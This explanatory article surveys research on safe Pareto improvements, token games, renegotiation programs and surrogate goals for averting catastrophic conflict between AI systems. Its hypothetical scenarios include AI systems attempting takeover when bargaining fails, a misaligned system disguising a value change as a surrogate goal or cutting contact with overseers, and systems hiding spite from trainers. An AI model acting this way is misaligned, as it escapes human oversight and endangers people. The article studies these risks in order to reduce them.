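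The two historical precedents DiGiovanni mentions are single combat, in which champions fight in place of armies, and counting coup, a practice of Native American peoples of the Great Plains in which a warrior could win honour by touching an enemy without killing him. Both comparisons are imperfect because a losing army could still fight.

Simulated war would also require the two systems to agree on an accurate simulation, which might depend on information about secret weapons and plans. To limit what they reveal, they might need something like the copies that inspect each other and report only what is necessary. The loser would have to be bound to give up the prize even if it could do better by fighting.

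### Token games

The solution to the Demand Game works only if Bobbesia can be sure that Aliceland's commission really treats an unarmed clash as a disaster. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) that this requires considerable insight into how the commission makes decisions. Such insight seems unattainable when the decision is made in the minds of people with a stake in the outcome.

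They propose a token game instead, a symbolic game whose outcomes the players have agreed in advance to translate into real actions. In a token version of Chicken, each player privately writes "Token Dare" or "Token Swerve" on paper, and they reveal their choices together. They then take the actions they agreed on for that pair of tokens. The players keep their original goals, so nobody has to verify that those goals have changed.

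Their promises concern only actions that others can see. Anyone can compare the papers with what the players did, so a player that broke its promise could face punishment in court or lose its reputation. If the agreement calls for a lottery, the players can use public randomness or a cryptographic coin toss. Cryptography can also replace the papers by letting each player commit to a choice without revealing it.

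This requirement is much weaker than transparency, but somebody must still be able to enforce the agreement. Two systems strong enough to destroy each other might not be deterred by a court. There are also cases where both players would rather not do what the tokens require, so neither has a reason to complain if both ignore them.

Players in a token game respond to its real payoffs, so making only the worst outcome less bad can change their choices and leave them worse off. Suppose two players of Chicken changed only the payoff from a crash, from -9 to -2 each. Each would then Dare unless it thought the other was at least 40% likely to Dare, up from about 17%. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance of a crash would rise from about 3% to 16%, and each player's expected payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2. To keep the players' choices the same, a token game has to change the payoffs in proportion.

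Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is a dispute over a seaway that melting ice has opened. By default, each country claims only the disputed part, either by announcement or by sending its navy. If one sends its navy and the other doesn't, they get 5 and 0. Claims to the full seaway are strictly dominated, but one combination of them is worth 8 to one country and −1 to the other, a higher total. If the countries use that combination two times in three and its reverse one time in three, they get 5 and 2 on average. In this way they can turn each default payoff v into 0.6v + 2. A war worth −10 to each would become an outcome worth −4. (The paper's table gives −5.5 for this cell, which doesn't fit the formula.)

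### Chicken with a third option

The 2026 paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld adds side payments. In its main example, B has a third option, Concede, which gives A a payoff of 8 and B a payoff of 0.

| | B Dares | B Swerves | B Concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| A Swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

B always does better to Swerve than to Concede, so by default the players are in ordinary Chicken. But conceding produces a total of 8, while the other outcomes produce at most 6. The players can share the extra 2 units by playing a token game in which each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5:

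| Tokens (A, B) | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery: both Dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both Swerve |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B Concedes and A pays B 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B Concedes and A pays B 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B Concedes and A pays B 4 |

In the second row, for example, conceding means A gets 8 and B gets 0, and the payment of 3 changes this to 5 and 3. Neither player does worse in any row than it would have in Chicken.

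The strategic problem is unchanged. If A thinks B will choose Token Dare with probability p, its expected payoff is 5 − 7p from Token Dare and 4 − p from Token Swerve. These are equal at p = 1/6, as in the original game, so a player with a given belief about its opponent should make the same choice in both games.

Adding 1 unit to every payoff would also be an SPI. A player who expected to win would prefer that version, because it raises the winning payoff from 5 to 6. A player who feared a crash would prefer the version in the table, which raises the crash payoff by 7 units instead of 1. The players might therefore disagree about which SPI to use.

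The first row is uncomfortable because the players have to crash on purpose five times in 12. If they always swerved after two Token Dares, both would have more reason to choose Token Dare. However, they could get the same payoffs by always swerving and then each destroying 5 units of something they value. If the crash stood for a war, this would be much better for bystanders and no worse for the players.

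### What burning, payments and bets add

Outcomes already on the Pareto frontier limit which token games can be SPIs. If the players might reach such an outcome by default, an SPI must leave its payoffs unchanged, because one player could gain only if the other lost. In ordinary Chicken, (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) are all on the frontier. The formula mv + b must therefore map 1, 3 and 5 to themselves, which it can do only by leaving every payoff unchanged. The crash has to stay at −9, even though both players want to improve it.

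Instructions like those in the Demand Game avoid this restriction because the commissions act on payoffs that differ from the countries' real ones. The restriction also disappears if the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, because they can then replace only the bad outcomes. In that case, according to the 2025 paper, an SPI exists whenever the players might otherwise end up short of the frontier.

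A plain token game uses only actions and lotteries from the original game. With two players, it can always provide an SPI if no default outcome is on the Pareto frontier, but never if two or more default outcomes with different payoffs are on it. If exactly one default outcome is on the frontier, whether a plain token game can provide an SPI depends on whether that outcome's payoffs are the best or worst that each player could get by default, and sometimes on whether the other outcomes leave room for improvement.

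**Burning utility** means committing to destroy something one values. It can help because the formula sometimes requires a payoff that no combination of actions produces. In Chicken with Concede, (1, 5) is on the frontier, so A's payoffs can't change unless the players can pay each other. B's payoffs could improve, but a plain token game can't make the crash better for B while keeping it at −9 for A. If the players can burn utility, they can both swerve, after which A destroys 12 units and B destroys 8, leaving A with −9 and B with −5.

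With burning, an SPI exists if no default outcome is on the frontier. One also exists if exactly one default payoff pair is on the frontier, provided that this pair gives a player their best default payoff and that player could also have received less by default. But in a two-player game with no plain token SPI, burning can never benefit both players.

**Side payments** create much more room for improvement, because only the total payoff matters. If the players would by default miss the highest available total, they can always reach it instead and share the gain. If they might reach it by default, an SPI exists only if some player gets the same payoff in every default outcome with the highest total. That payoff must also be the player's best or worst among the default outcomes, and at least one default outcome must give the player a different payoff. Ordinary Chicken fails this test, since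 three outcomes have the highest total of 6 and give each player 5, 3 or 1. But if A got 6 instead of 5 for winning, only A's win would have the highest total. Each of A's payoffs v could then become 0.8v + 1.2, which raises its crash payoff from −9 to −6, while B's payoffs stay the same.

Outside bettors make an SPI possible even in ordinary Chicken. The players create a security that pays its holder 24 if both choose Token Dare and nothing otherwise, and they sell it to an outsider. Whichever tokens they choose, both players actually Swerve and then make payments that reproduce the payoffs of Chicken. For instance, if both choose Token Dare, each player gets 3 from swerving and pays 12 to the holder, for a net payoff of −9.

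An outsider who expects each player to choose Token Dare with probability 1/6 expects the security to pay its 24 one time in 36, so it is worth 24/36 = 2/3 to them. The players split this price equally and keep it whatever happens. If the outsider is right about the probabilities, the players' expected total welfare rises from 16/3 to 6, the most the game allows, and nobody crashes.

The sale must not affect how the players choose their tokens, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld impose several conditions. The players make no other commitments beforehand, because they could otherwise raise the price by promising to be reckless. The buyer has no further influence on the players, because it would profit if both chose Token Dare. A third party holds the money and keeps the price secret until the game is over, so the players learn nothing about each other from it.

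Under these conditions, an SPI exists in nearly every game if a buyer will pay something for any security that might pay out. The exceptions are games where every default outcome has the same total and no dropped outcome has a higher total. If no outsider will bet, two groups playing separate games can swap their securities.

The table applies these results to three versions of Chicken.

| | Ordinary Chicken | Chicken where A gets 6 for winning | Chicken with Concede |
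|---|---|---|---|
| Plain token game | No SPI | No SPI | No SPI |
| With burning | No SPI | No SPI | Only B gains |
| With payments | No SPI | Only A gains | Both gain |
| With an outside bettor | Both gain | Both gain | Both gain |

The stronger methods would be hard to use in a conflict that threatened civilisation. Their theory lets players pay any amount, but a payment that hurt as much as a ruinous war might exceed everything a player owned. A buyer would also have to be confident of collecting its money after the players had done badly, and a buyer with no stake in the result might be hard to find. Burning is more promising in this respect if AI systems value things they can destroy without hurting people.

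### How often SPIs exist in random games

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often each method works on 350,000 randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 of each size from 3×3 to 9×9. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, removed dominated options, and looked for SPIs. They did not test outside bettors, whose usefulness they had already supported with theorems. The percentages below cover all sizes together.

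| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Agreeing on a single outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Giving representatives new goals | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Giving representatives new goals, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Plain token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

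Token games with payments produce an SPI in nearly half of all games, far more than any other method. But in most of those games only one player can gain, so the other has no positive reason to take part. If both players must gain, token games with payments produce an SPI only slightly more often than giving representatives new goals and allowing payments.

The rates also depend on which options the players rule out. Also ruling out options that were worse than some random mixture of others raised the rate from 9.0% to 13.5% for plain token games and from 46.3% to 51.6% for token games with payments. Drawing payoffs from a normal distribution gave similar results overall.

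These percentages help compare methods, but they don't estimate how many real conflicts have an SPI. One player's payoffs in a random game are unrelated to the other's, whereas in a conflict, war is usually bad for both sides and a concession benefits one side at the other's expense. Ordinary Chicken has these features, and none of the methods in the table provides an SPI for it.

On the other hand, real adversaries usually have more options than a simple model includes. The Demand Game has an SPI only because the countries could send unarmed leaders, which neither would do by default. Without those seemingly irrelevant options, the model would be just a game of Chicken. People looking for SPIs in a real dispute should therefore pay particular attention to harmless actions that nobody would normally take.

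The test also counts only the players' own payoffs. Two SPIs can be equally good for the players even if one includes deliberate crashes and the other replaces them with payments. A more informative test for catastrophic conflict would generate games from models of actual disputes, such as bargaining under the threat of war, and measure how much of the harm to everyone else an SPI would prevent.

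## Whether each party would accept a safe Pareto improvement

A safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone better off if all the parties adopt it and otherwise bargain as they would have. But each party decides for itself whether to take part, and it may worry that its willingness will change how others bargain. DiGiovanni describes three reasons a party might refuse:

- Others who take part may demand more, because a failed bargain now costs them less. Kovarik's merchant does this when he orders his caravan to resist unarmed bandits.
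- Others who stay out may demand more from anyone who takes part, perhaps because they mistake its willingness for weakness.
- The parties may insist on different SPIs and end up with none. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, written in 2024 and published in 2025) gives the most developed answer. It proves that, under certain assumptions, rational agents would each choose to accept a safe Pareto improvement despite all three risks.

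### Keeping the demands but changing the fallback

The proof relies on renegotiation programs, which are bargaining policies that keep their original demands but, if conflict results, accept a matching proposal for a less harmful outcome.

In DiGiovanni's example, AI systems A and B are negotiating over what values to give a successor. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over. They simultaneously submit programs to a central server to bargain for them. A's program demands a 50% share of the successor's values, whatever happens. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130%, so B's device goes off.

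Now suppose both systems use renegotiation programs. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, but each also proposes that, if the other refuses, both should attempt a takeover without any doomsday devices. Since the proposals match, that is what they do. Each program follows this logic:

```
read the other agent's program
if it is not a renegotiation program:
    do what my original program would do
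else:
    work out what our two original programs would do together
    if the result is conflict, and we both propose
    the same better outcome:
        do my part of that outcome
    else:
        do what my original program would do
```

Neither system has conceded anything, because A has not accepted 20% and B has not accepted 50%. A contest for control could still do great harm, but the two systems could choose a milder fallback instead, such as a simulated war.

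Renegotiation programs can also help in ordinary Chicken, where token games can help only with an outside bettor. This is because programs that can read each other can replace the crash and leave the other outcomes unchanged.

### Why an agent would add a fallback

Suppose A is deciding whether to replace its original program with the renegotiation version. There are three possibilities:

- B's program does not renegotiate. A's program then makes its original demands, and A gets the same result as before, provided that B's program treats both versions alike.
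- B's program renegotiates but proposes a different fallback. Both programs act as their original versions would have, so again nothing changes.
- B's program proposes the same fallback. A then does better whenever the original programs would have ended in conflict.

A therefore never loses by adding the fallback and sometimes gains, however likely it thinks each possibility is. The same reasoning applies to B, and the proof covers any number of players.

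DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé assume that each player chooses the program that is best according to its own beliefs about what the others will do, and that these beliefs may be wrong. Economists call this a subjective equilibrium. This concept suits the problem well because two agents that predicted each other correctly would have little trouble avoiding conflict.

This argument holds only if B treats both versions of A's program alike. If B's program demanded 60% from ordinary programs and 80% from renegotiation programs, A might be better off without the fallback. The paper therefore assumes that players are certain nobody will punish renegotiation in this way. It argues that B has no obvious reason to respond differently to A's new program, because that program behaves just as the old one would have when the two players' programs do not renegotiate with each other.

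The proof shows only that A does at least as well with the fallback, so it also needs the assumption that an agent will choose to renegotiate if it expects the same payoff either way. This is plausible if renegotiating has no downside, but even a small loss or risk could matter to an agent that thought a matching proposal very unlikely.

### Agreeing on a fallback

Because the proposals must match, the selection problem returns. A might propose a 50–50 split as the fallback while B proposes 80–20, which would leave them no closer to a deal.

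In DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's solution, each program announces a set of fallbacks it would accept. If the sets overlap, both programs use the same rule to pick an outcome from the overlap, and the rule never picks an outcome if another one in the overlap is better for both.

They illustrate this with two AI assistants, A and B, arranging a meeting for their users. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A's user and 1 to B's, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. This can happen if each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

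Now suppose A announces that, if this happens, it will accept any outcome worth at most 1 to B. That includes slot 1, which A likes best, and slot 3. B likewise accepts any outcome worth at most 1 to A. The best outcome that both accept is slot 3, so they meet then, and each gets 1.

A gives up nothing by including slot 3. If B also accepts slot 1, the rule will pick slot 1, because it is better for A and no worse for B. More generous offers would be riskier, such as a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each party on average. If A included the coin toss, the rule might pick it even when B would have accepted slot 1, and A would get 2 instead of 3. B would also have a reason to stop accepting slot 1.

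The payoff of 1 is what each assistant gets from the efficient outcome it likes least. The paper calls this pair of payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. The paper's main theorem is that an agent never does worse, by its own estimate, if it is also willing to fall back to this level. If all the agents are willing to do so, none gets less than its payoff in the Pareto meet minimum.

When parties are dividing something, each party's least favorite efficient outcome is usually the one where the other side takes everything. The theorem therefore guarantees that each party does at least as well as if it had conceded completely. If Kennedy and Khrushchev would each have preferred complete surrender to total nuclear war, a guarantee like this would have ruled out such a war.

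The guarantee is worth much less to an agent that considers total defeat about as bad as war. It also doesn't cover harm the fallback might do to people neither party cares about.

Several details of the construction matter:

- A's set has to depend on B's program. If A offered slot 3 to every opponent, the rule might sometimes pick it over an outcome that A would have liked better. A should add it only where it would otherwise have done worse.
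- Both programs must use the same rule for picking an outcome. The paper argues that this does not create another bargaining problem, because the players can get the same results under any rule by adjusting their sets. They only need to match, much as drivers need to use the same side of the road.
- Adding outcomes that are at least as good for everyone must never lead the rule to a result that is worse for someone.
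- The players need a continuous range of possible outcomes, which they could create with lotteries.

The paper shows that renegotiating repeatedly, with each round starting from the result of the last, need not help agents much. Each agent may expect the other to concede nearly everything by the final round, and so make only tiny concessions itself. If both do this, every round brings an improvement, but they finish barely above the guaranteed minimum.

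### How hard selection is in random games

Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied the problem of selecting a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) in the 350,000 random games they used to compare methods. They treated the selection as a bargaining problem in which the players return to the original game if they fail to agree. They valued each SPI by a player's average gain, assuming that every outcome left after removing dominated options was equally likely.

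The second column of the table gives the share of games in which the players prefer different SPIs, counting only games where both can gain. For the games where they disagree, the last two columns give a player's average gain as a share of the most it could gain from any SPI, first if the other player gets its favourite SPI and then if they use Nash's bargaining solution.

| Method | Players prefer different SPIs | Gain under the other player's favourite | Gain under Nash's solution |
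|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 35% | 14% | 67% |
| Agreeing on a single outcome, with payments | 53% | 10% | 55% |
| Giving representatives new goals | 3% | 46% | 82% |
| Giving representatives new goals, with payments | 61% | 7% | 54% |
| Plain token game | 39% | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with burning | 39% | 14% | 68% |
| Token game with payments | 63% | 9% | 62% |

Payments make SPIs possible in more games but make it harder to choose one, because the players can use payments to shift gains from one side to the other. Choosing is easiest when players give their representatives new goals without payments. The players rarely disagree under that method, so its last two figures are based on only 759 games.

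A player that accepts the other's favourite improvement usually gets only a small part of what it could have gained. A compromise gives each player more than half on average, and other standard bargaining solutions give similar results. The players therefore have good reason to compromise, but many ordinary disputes end badly even though the players in them also have good reason to compromise.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that selecting an SPI would be harder in some ways in practice. They assume that everyone knows how much each SPI is worth to everyone else, but an SPI's value to a player depends on how that player expects the original game to go, which the player may keep secret or misrepresent. They also do not test renegotiation programs, which can settle on a fallback without agreeing on a single favourite.

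In other ways, random games may make choosing between safe Pareto improvements look harder than it would be in a catastrophic conflict. If every serious proposal would replace a ruinous war with something mild, each side would get most of the benefit even from the proposal the other side prefers.

### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that agents choose their programs simultaneously and independently, but a real AI system might announce a commitment first to influence its rival. DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the core argument does not seem to depend on simultaneous choice, but that this needs a more precise check. More speculatively, advanced systems might respond to the beliefs and reasoning behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself.

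The order of moves also matters if the parties have secrets. The theorem assumes that all parties know each other's payoffs. If A moves first and B does not know how much A fears conflict, A's decision to offer a fallback might reveal this fear. This resembles Kovarik's worry that agents would refuse harmless substitutes to look tough. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé expect they could extend their approach to private information but have not done so in this paper.

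Suppose A offers B a fallback only if B does not bargain harder against agents that use safe Pareto improvements. Bargaining harder then seems self-defeating for B, because it would lose the fallback. DiGiovanni concludes that A should not expect B to bargain harder.

James Faville and Lukas Finnveden have pointed out a weakness in this argument. It assumes that B examines A's program closely enough to notice the condition. But B may worry that basing its demands on such details would let a rival exploit it, as Soto argues in connection with commitment races. B might therefore consider only whether A uses SPIs. If B believed that agents who do usually give in more easily, it might demand more from all of them. A renegotiation program would not give in to the higher demand, so the two sides could end up in a conflict that A would have avoided without the fallback.

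Finnveden also noticed a flaw in the paper's second algorithm, which uses sets of fallbacks. When the guaranteed minimum is added, A's program offers that minimum to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, however aggressively the opponent renegotiates. In the meeting example, B might have accepted slot 1 for fear of having no meeting. Once B knows that A will settle for slot 3 anyway, it can hold out for slot 2 at little risk. A may then get a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

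This makes it hard to justify the theorem's assumption that players are certain their opponents will not respond in this way, though it does not make the theorem false. The natural fix is for A to offer slot 3 only if B renegotiates no more aggressively than it would have without the offer. DiGiovanni thinks this looks straightforward but had not confirmed it formally when the agenda appeared in April 2026.

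The repair would work only if A could tell how B would have renegotiated without the offer. In the theorem, A can tell because it can read B's code and check it against any hypothetical opponent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of the paper, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, therefore limits the result to agents that are "sufficiently transparent to each other". Present AI systems are much less transparent than this.

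A surrogate goal might make verification easier. If B has one and makes all the bargaining decisions on its side, it has its own reasons to avoid reckless demands, because a surrogate threat, if carried out, would go against its goals. A might then need to verify only B's goal, not everything B would have done in other circumstances. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to investigate whether this works.

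### Demands that rise because a fallback exists

A renegotiation program makes the same demands as the original program inside it, but an agent that expects a fallback may choose a more aggressive original program. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people with insurance take less care. In the meeting example, an assistant that can count on slot 3 as a fallback never does worse by insisting on its favourite slot than by giving way. If both insist, each gets a payoff of 1, whereas without the fallback one might have given way and let the other get 3.

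A party might therefore agree to an SPI only if taking part does not increase the demands it faces. DiGiovanni suggests two versions of this condition, while warning that the definitions may change:

- **Participation independence** means that an agent's demands are the same as if the other party had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence** means that an agent's demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that the other party would not take part.

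In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% whether or not the other party takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other would stay out. The agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

For example, suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will demand 40 and a 10% chance that B will demand 50. A gets what it demands if the two demands total no more than 100, so it can be sure of 50 units by demanding 50. If it demands 60, there is a 10% chance of conflict.

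- If conflict would cost A 100 units, demanding 60 is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 44 units on average, so A demands 50.
- If A expects a fallback worth 0 instead, demanding 60 is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 units, so A demands 60.

A has to choose before it learns whether B will take part, so B faces a demand for 60 units either way.

The argument for participation independence is that it leaves B's bargaining position no worse than if B had refused the safe Pareto improvement. Agents in the 2024 theorem's setting satisfy this condition automatically because they choose their programs independently. The condition, together with the assumptions about beliefs, is enough to make each agent willing to take part.

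But B may still be worse off than if A had never expected an SPI. If B does not take part, A's demand for 60 units creates what A estimates is a 10% risk of real conflict, which a demand for 50 would have avoided. Foreknowledge independence would prevent this, so a developer could give its system the ability to use SPIs without making conflict more likely with systems that refused to use them. DiGiovanni says some researchers consider the condition important, although it is less clear exactly why an agent should insist on it.

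Foreknowledge independence could also be much harder to achieve, because expecting an SPI might influence decisions made long before any negotiation. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who plans to have an AI system manage their resources in 20 years. If they know the system will have a surrogate goal, they may make different choices in the meantime, including about how to train it.

### Why compare only with the default?

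Oesterheld has identified what he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original approach, an SPI is better for everyone than the default, where each representative plays the original game. But the parties could give their representatives many other instructions, and showing that an SPI is better than the default does not show that a party would choose it over those.

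Under the Demand Game's SPI, for example, Aliceland and Bobbesia each tell their commission to treat a harmless clash of unarmed claims as worth −3. Suppose Aliceland instead tells its commission the truth. Claiming the desert is then better for Aliceland whatever Bobbesia does, so its commission always makes a claim. If Bobbesia's commission knows this but still treats a clash as worth −3, it will not make a claim. Aliceland then gets 2 and Bobbesia gets 0, whereas under the SPI each could expect 1 if their commissions played the mixed equilibrium.

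Conditional instructions would prevent this, but it would still be unclear why both countries would choose those instructions over others that suited them better.

DiGiovanni describes two possible answers. One is to find a change that improves on any instructions the parties might have given, so that no default has special status. Renegotiation programs are an attempt to do this. If Aliceland prefers another strategy to the default, it can use that strategy as its original program and add a fallback. However, each party will want the fallback only if the assumptions about punishment still hold, and the parties may still choose more aggressive original programs because they expect a fallback.

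Oesterheld suggests splitting the decision into stages, which he calls decision factorization. An agent would first decide whether to adopt a surrogate goal, and only then decide what other commitments to make. Because it would already care about the surrogate when making those later decisions, it would have less reason to exploit the fact that a failed threat no longer harms its original goal. This approach depends on that order, so it may not help an agent that has already committed to a bargaining position.

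## What developers could do early

AI systems that try to do what their overseers want might seem able to deal with conflict on their own. Few overseers want a ruinous war, an aligned system would ask before starting one, and a system capable of fighting such a war should also be good at negotiating. If so, developers could put all their effort into alignment and leave bargaining to the systems.

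Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni answered this objection in their 2022 series for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They focus on what they call unendorsed conflict, which results from decisions that none of the systems' overseers would approve of after careful reflection. They exclude wars that overseers order for bad reasons, because better AI design would not change those motives.

### Where intent alignment falls short

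Intent-aligned systems can fight a war that their overseers would reject only if at least one system mishandles the dispute and consulting the overseers fails to prevent the war.

A system that wants peace might still mishandle a dispute because it lacks an ability that bargaining requires, such as proving what it knows or making a promise that a rival will believe. Its developers may have settled on a design that can do neither.

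An AI system might also misread what its overseers want. Suppose it is playing the version of Chicken described earlier and thinks there is a 10% chance that its opponent will Dare. If it believes its overseers value a crash at −9, it will choose to Dare. But if they actually value a crash at −99, Daring is worth −5.4 to them and Swerving is worth 2.8. The system would then choose badly even though it was trying to serve them and had judged its opponent correctly. Overseers may also care about how it bargains, including what it treats as a fair offer and how long it thinks before committing itself, but they may never have told it these preferences or even worked them out for themselves.

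Consultation should catch many of these errors, but it can't help if a catastrophe has killed the overseers or made them unreachable, or if events move faster than people can follow. A system that has advised its overseers for years might have unintentionally distorted their judgement. And if they approved a dangerous commitment long ago, the system may have no reason to consult them again before acting on it.

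Such a war is possible but not necessarily likely. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni expect the main disagreements to be quantitative, such as how likely the various conflicts are and how the benefits of work on conflict compare with those of more work on alignment. Aligned AI assistants might also do much of the research faster than people can, which is a good reason to leave them any question that can wait. But they may arrive too late to influence some decisions, including how developers train the assistants themselves to bargain.

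Rival systems may also be unable to fix an incompatibility they start with. In a 2021 Center on Long-Term Risk article on coordination, Stefan Torges points out that any rule for dividing the gains will favour one side. If one system uses Nash's rule and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they must bargain over which to adopt, and may disagree about how to settle that too. Torges accepts that reasonable systems might escape this regress by looking together for principles both could accept, but he doubts that training is guaranteed to produce systems that reason this way.

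### The main options

Early work is most valuable where a decision made now would be hard to reverse later. The table compares six measures that developers could take or prepare for.

| Measure | What it requires | What speaks for it | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the SPI option open | Rules that leave room for SPIs, and systems that understand them | It costs little and doesn't require choosing an SPI now | A misaligned system abuses the exceptions |
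| Adopt surrogate goals before other bargaining commitments | A well-tested goal that rivals can verify | The system sets its demands while it still has something to lose from a failed threat | The goal is badly chosen, or a rival commits first |
| Avoid hasty irreversible commitments | Systems that look for alternatives before binding themselves | Other remedies remain available | Rivals exploit a system that they expect to wait |
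| Train against spite and needless punishment | Control over the early stages of training | It might help even if alignment fails | The system becomes a pushover, or learns to hide its spite |
| Agree on compatible systems | Shared training methods and joint tests | Nobody gains by abandoning a shared standard alone | Each developer holds out for the standard that favours it |
| Build one joint system | A merger or shared project | The developers' systems never have to bargain with each other | It concentrates power, and other developers may stay out |

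### Keeping the SPI option open

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. One danger is SPI lock-out, an early decision that removes the option or the incentive to use an SPI later.

In DiGiovanni's example, developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval, so that it doesn't acquire aims nobody chose. Suppose a war between AI systems then wipes out humanity, but this system survives. It may still care about what happens next, for instance because a rival threatens to create people and make them suffer. A surrogate goal could redirect that threat towards something harmless, but the system isn't allowed to adopt one because no humans are left to approve the change.

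DiGiovanni suggests letting an AI system change its values without approval if it is adopting a surrogate goal and has no way to consult humans. He thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. The risk depends on how well developers define the exception, since a misaligned system could describe some other change as a surrogate goal or arrange to lose contact with its overseers. Developers could reduce this risk by approving a particular surrogate goal in advance. They could also let the system respond to surrogate threats as a matter of policy, which would not require changing its values.

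A crude commitment could have the same effect as the rule. If a system has irrevocably bound itself to wage a real war whenever a rival rejects its demands, it can't later agree to simulate the war instead. Other commitments, such as one to demand more from anyone who offers a fallback, would leave the system able to use an SPI but give its rivals a reason to refuse.

Some SPIs also need preparation. The token games of Sauerberg and Oesterheld rely on promises that others can check against the players' actions, so a developer might need to keep records that a rival would trust. Such records would also be useful for many other agreements.

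Even if nobody locks out SPIs, AI systems might start using them only after a conflict has broken out. DiGiovanni emphasizes this danger less because developers are more likely to agree to keep the option of using SPIs open than to prioritize them.

### Surrogate goals before other commitments

Surrogate goals may work only in the order Oesterheld suggests, in which an agent adopts the goal before making any other bargaining commitment. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units, the agent demanded 60 instead of 50 once it expected a harmless fallback. An agent that sets its demand first, knowing that its successor will have a surrogate goal, may also demand 60, and the successor would inherit that demand. An agent that already had the surrogate goal would still have 100 units at stake, so it would demand 50.

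A developer could follow this order and still put off both the surrogate goal and the other commitments until it understood them better. Waiting is attractive because changing a system's goals is itself a kind of commitment, and a poorly designed surrogate goal could make threats more common.

If a developer waits, a rival may commit first. If that turns out to make SPIs harder to agree on, a developer that waited too long could lock itself out of them. It is also unclear how many decisions a developer would have to leave to a system that already had its surrogate goal.

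### Avoiding hasty commitments

A system that has not yet made a binding commitment can still accept a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), disclose what it knows or join an agreement between developers. Developers could train systems to look for less drastic alternatives before making an irreversible commitment, and to consider whether it needs to be unconditional. In the 2022 series, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni say that one of the two most promising technical directions is work on preventing aligned systems from locking in catastrophic bargaining decisions.

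An agent that others expect to wait before committing can lose a commitment race. A developer might therefore be reluctant to promise publicly that its system will always deliberate first, even if it wants every system to do so. General caution could also delay useful commitments, such as a promise to accept a matching fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that trying to prevent lock-out could have large, harmful side effects. This is one reason it focuses on clear mistakes in reasoning instead of trying to change how models bargain in general.

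An extremely cautious developer could build a system that accepts any agreement a rival proposes. Such a system would never cause a bargaining failure, but Torges doubts that any developer would accept one so easy to exploit. Once developers make their systems less accommodating, bargaining can fail again.

### Training against spite and needless punishment

Most of these measures assume that developers can get an AI system to bargain roughly as they intend, but training against spite might help even if they can't. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggest that broad changes to early training could make a system less spiteful or less risk-seeking, even if it ended up with goals that nobody wanted.

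Developers may be unable to predict exactly what a system will come to value, but they can see whether its training rewards it for harming others. Similarly, an observer of human evolution could hardly have predicted the particular things people would care about, but might well have predicted that creatures who competed and cooperated in groups would sometimes want to help or harm each other. Developers could therefore reward agents for how well they do in absolute terms instead of selecting them for beating their rivals.

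Developers would have to act early, because a system that understands its training well enough might behave kindly only because its trainers reward kindness, while keeping whatever goals it already has. Removing competition between agents might not be enough either, since systems can also learn spite from people.

Developers would also have to decide which kinds of punishment are needless. Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing unfair demands is a form of punishment, and a system unwilling to punish at all would be easy to exploit. Developers would do better to target punishment that continues when it no longer deters anyone, or that rules out every settlement except one.

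A separate group at the Center on Long-Term Risk studies how personality traits that a model acquires in training carry over to new situations. In 2026 the Center decided to focus this work on malevolent personas. The findings could help developers remove spite if methods that change a model's displayed personality also change its goals.

### Agreements between developers

Torges argues that today's developers may find it easier to agree than their systems would later, partly because they know less about who would benefit. Suppose there are two bargaining standards, each favoring a different developer. Each developer would get 60 units under the standard that favors it and 40 under the other. Without a common standard, they would end up in a conflict worth 0 to both.

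In an illustrative case, a far-sighted system would know which standard gave it 60 units and which gave it 40. If holding out for the better standard would either succeed or lead to conflict, the system would hold out whenever the risk of conflict was below one in three. A developer that was only 55% sure which standard favoured it would expect 51 units from one and 49 from the other, so it would hold out only if the risk was below about 4%.

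Torges also expects human psychology to help. People tend to fear losses more than they value equal gains, and they are often not very sensitive to differences between very large quantities. Both tendencies make avoiding a catastrophe seem more important than winning a larger share of a vast prize. But a company that believes it is ahead, or a government backing it, may already have a fair idea of which rules would favour the stronger side.

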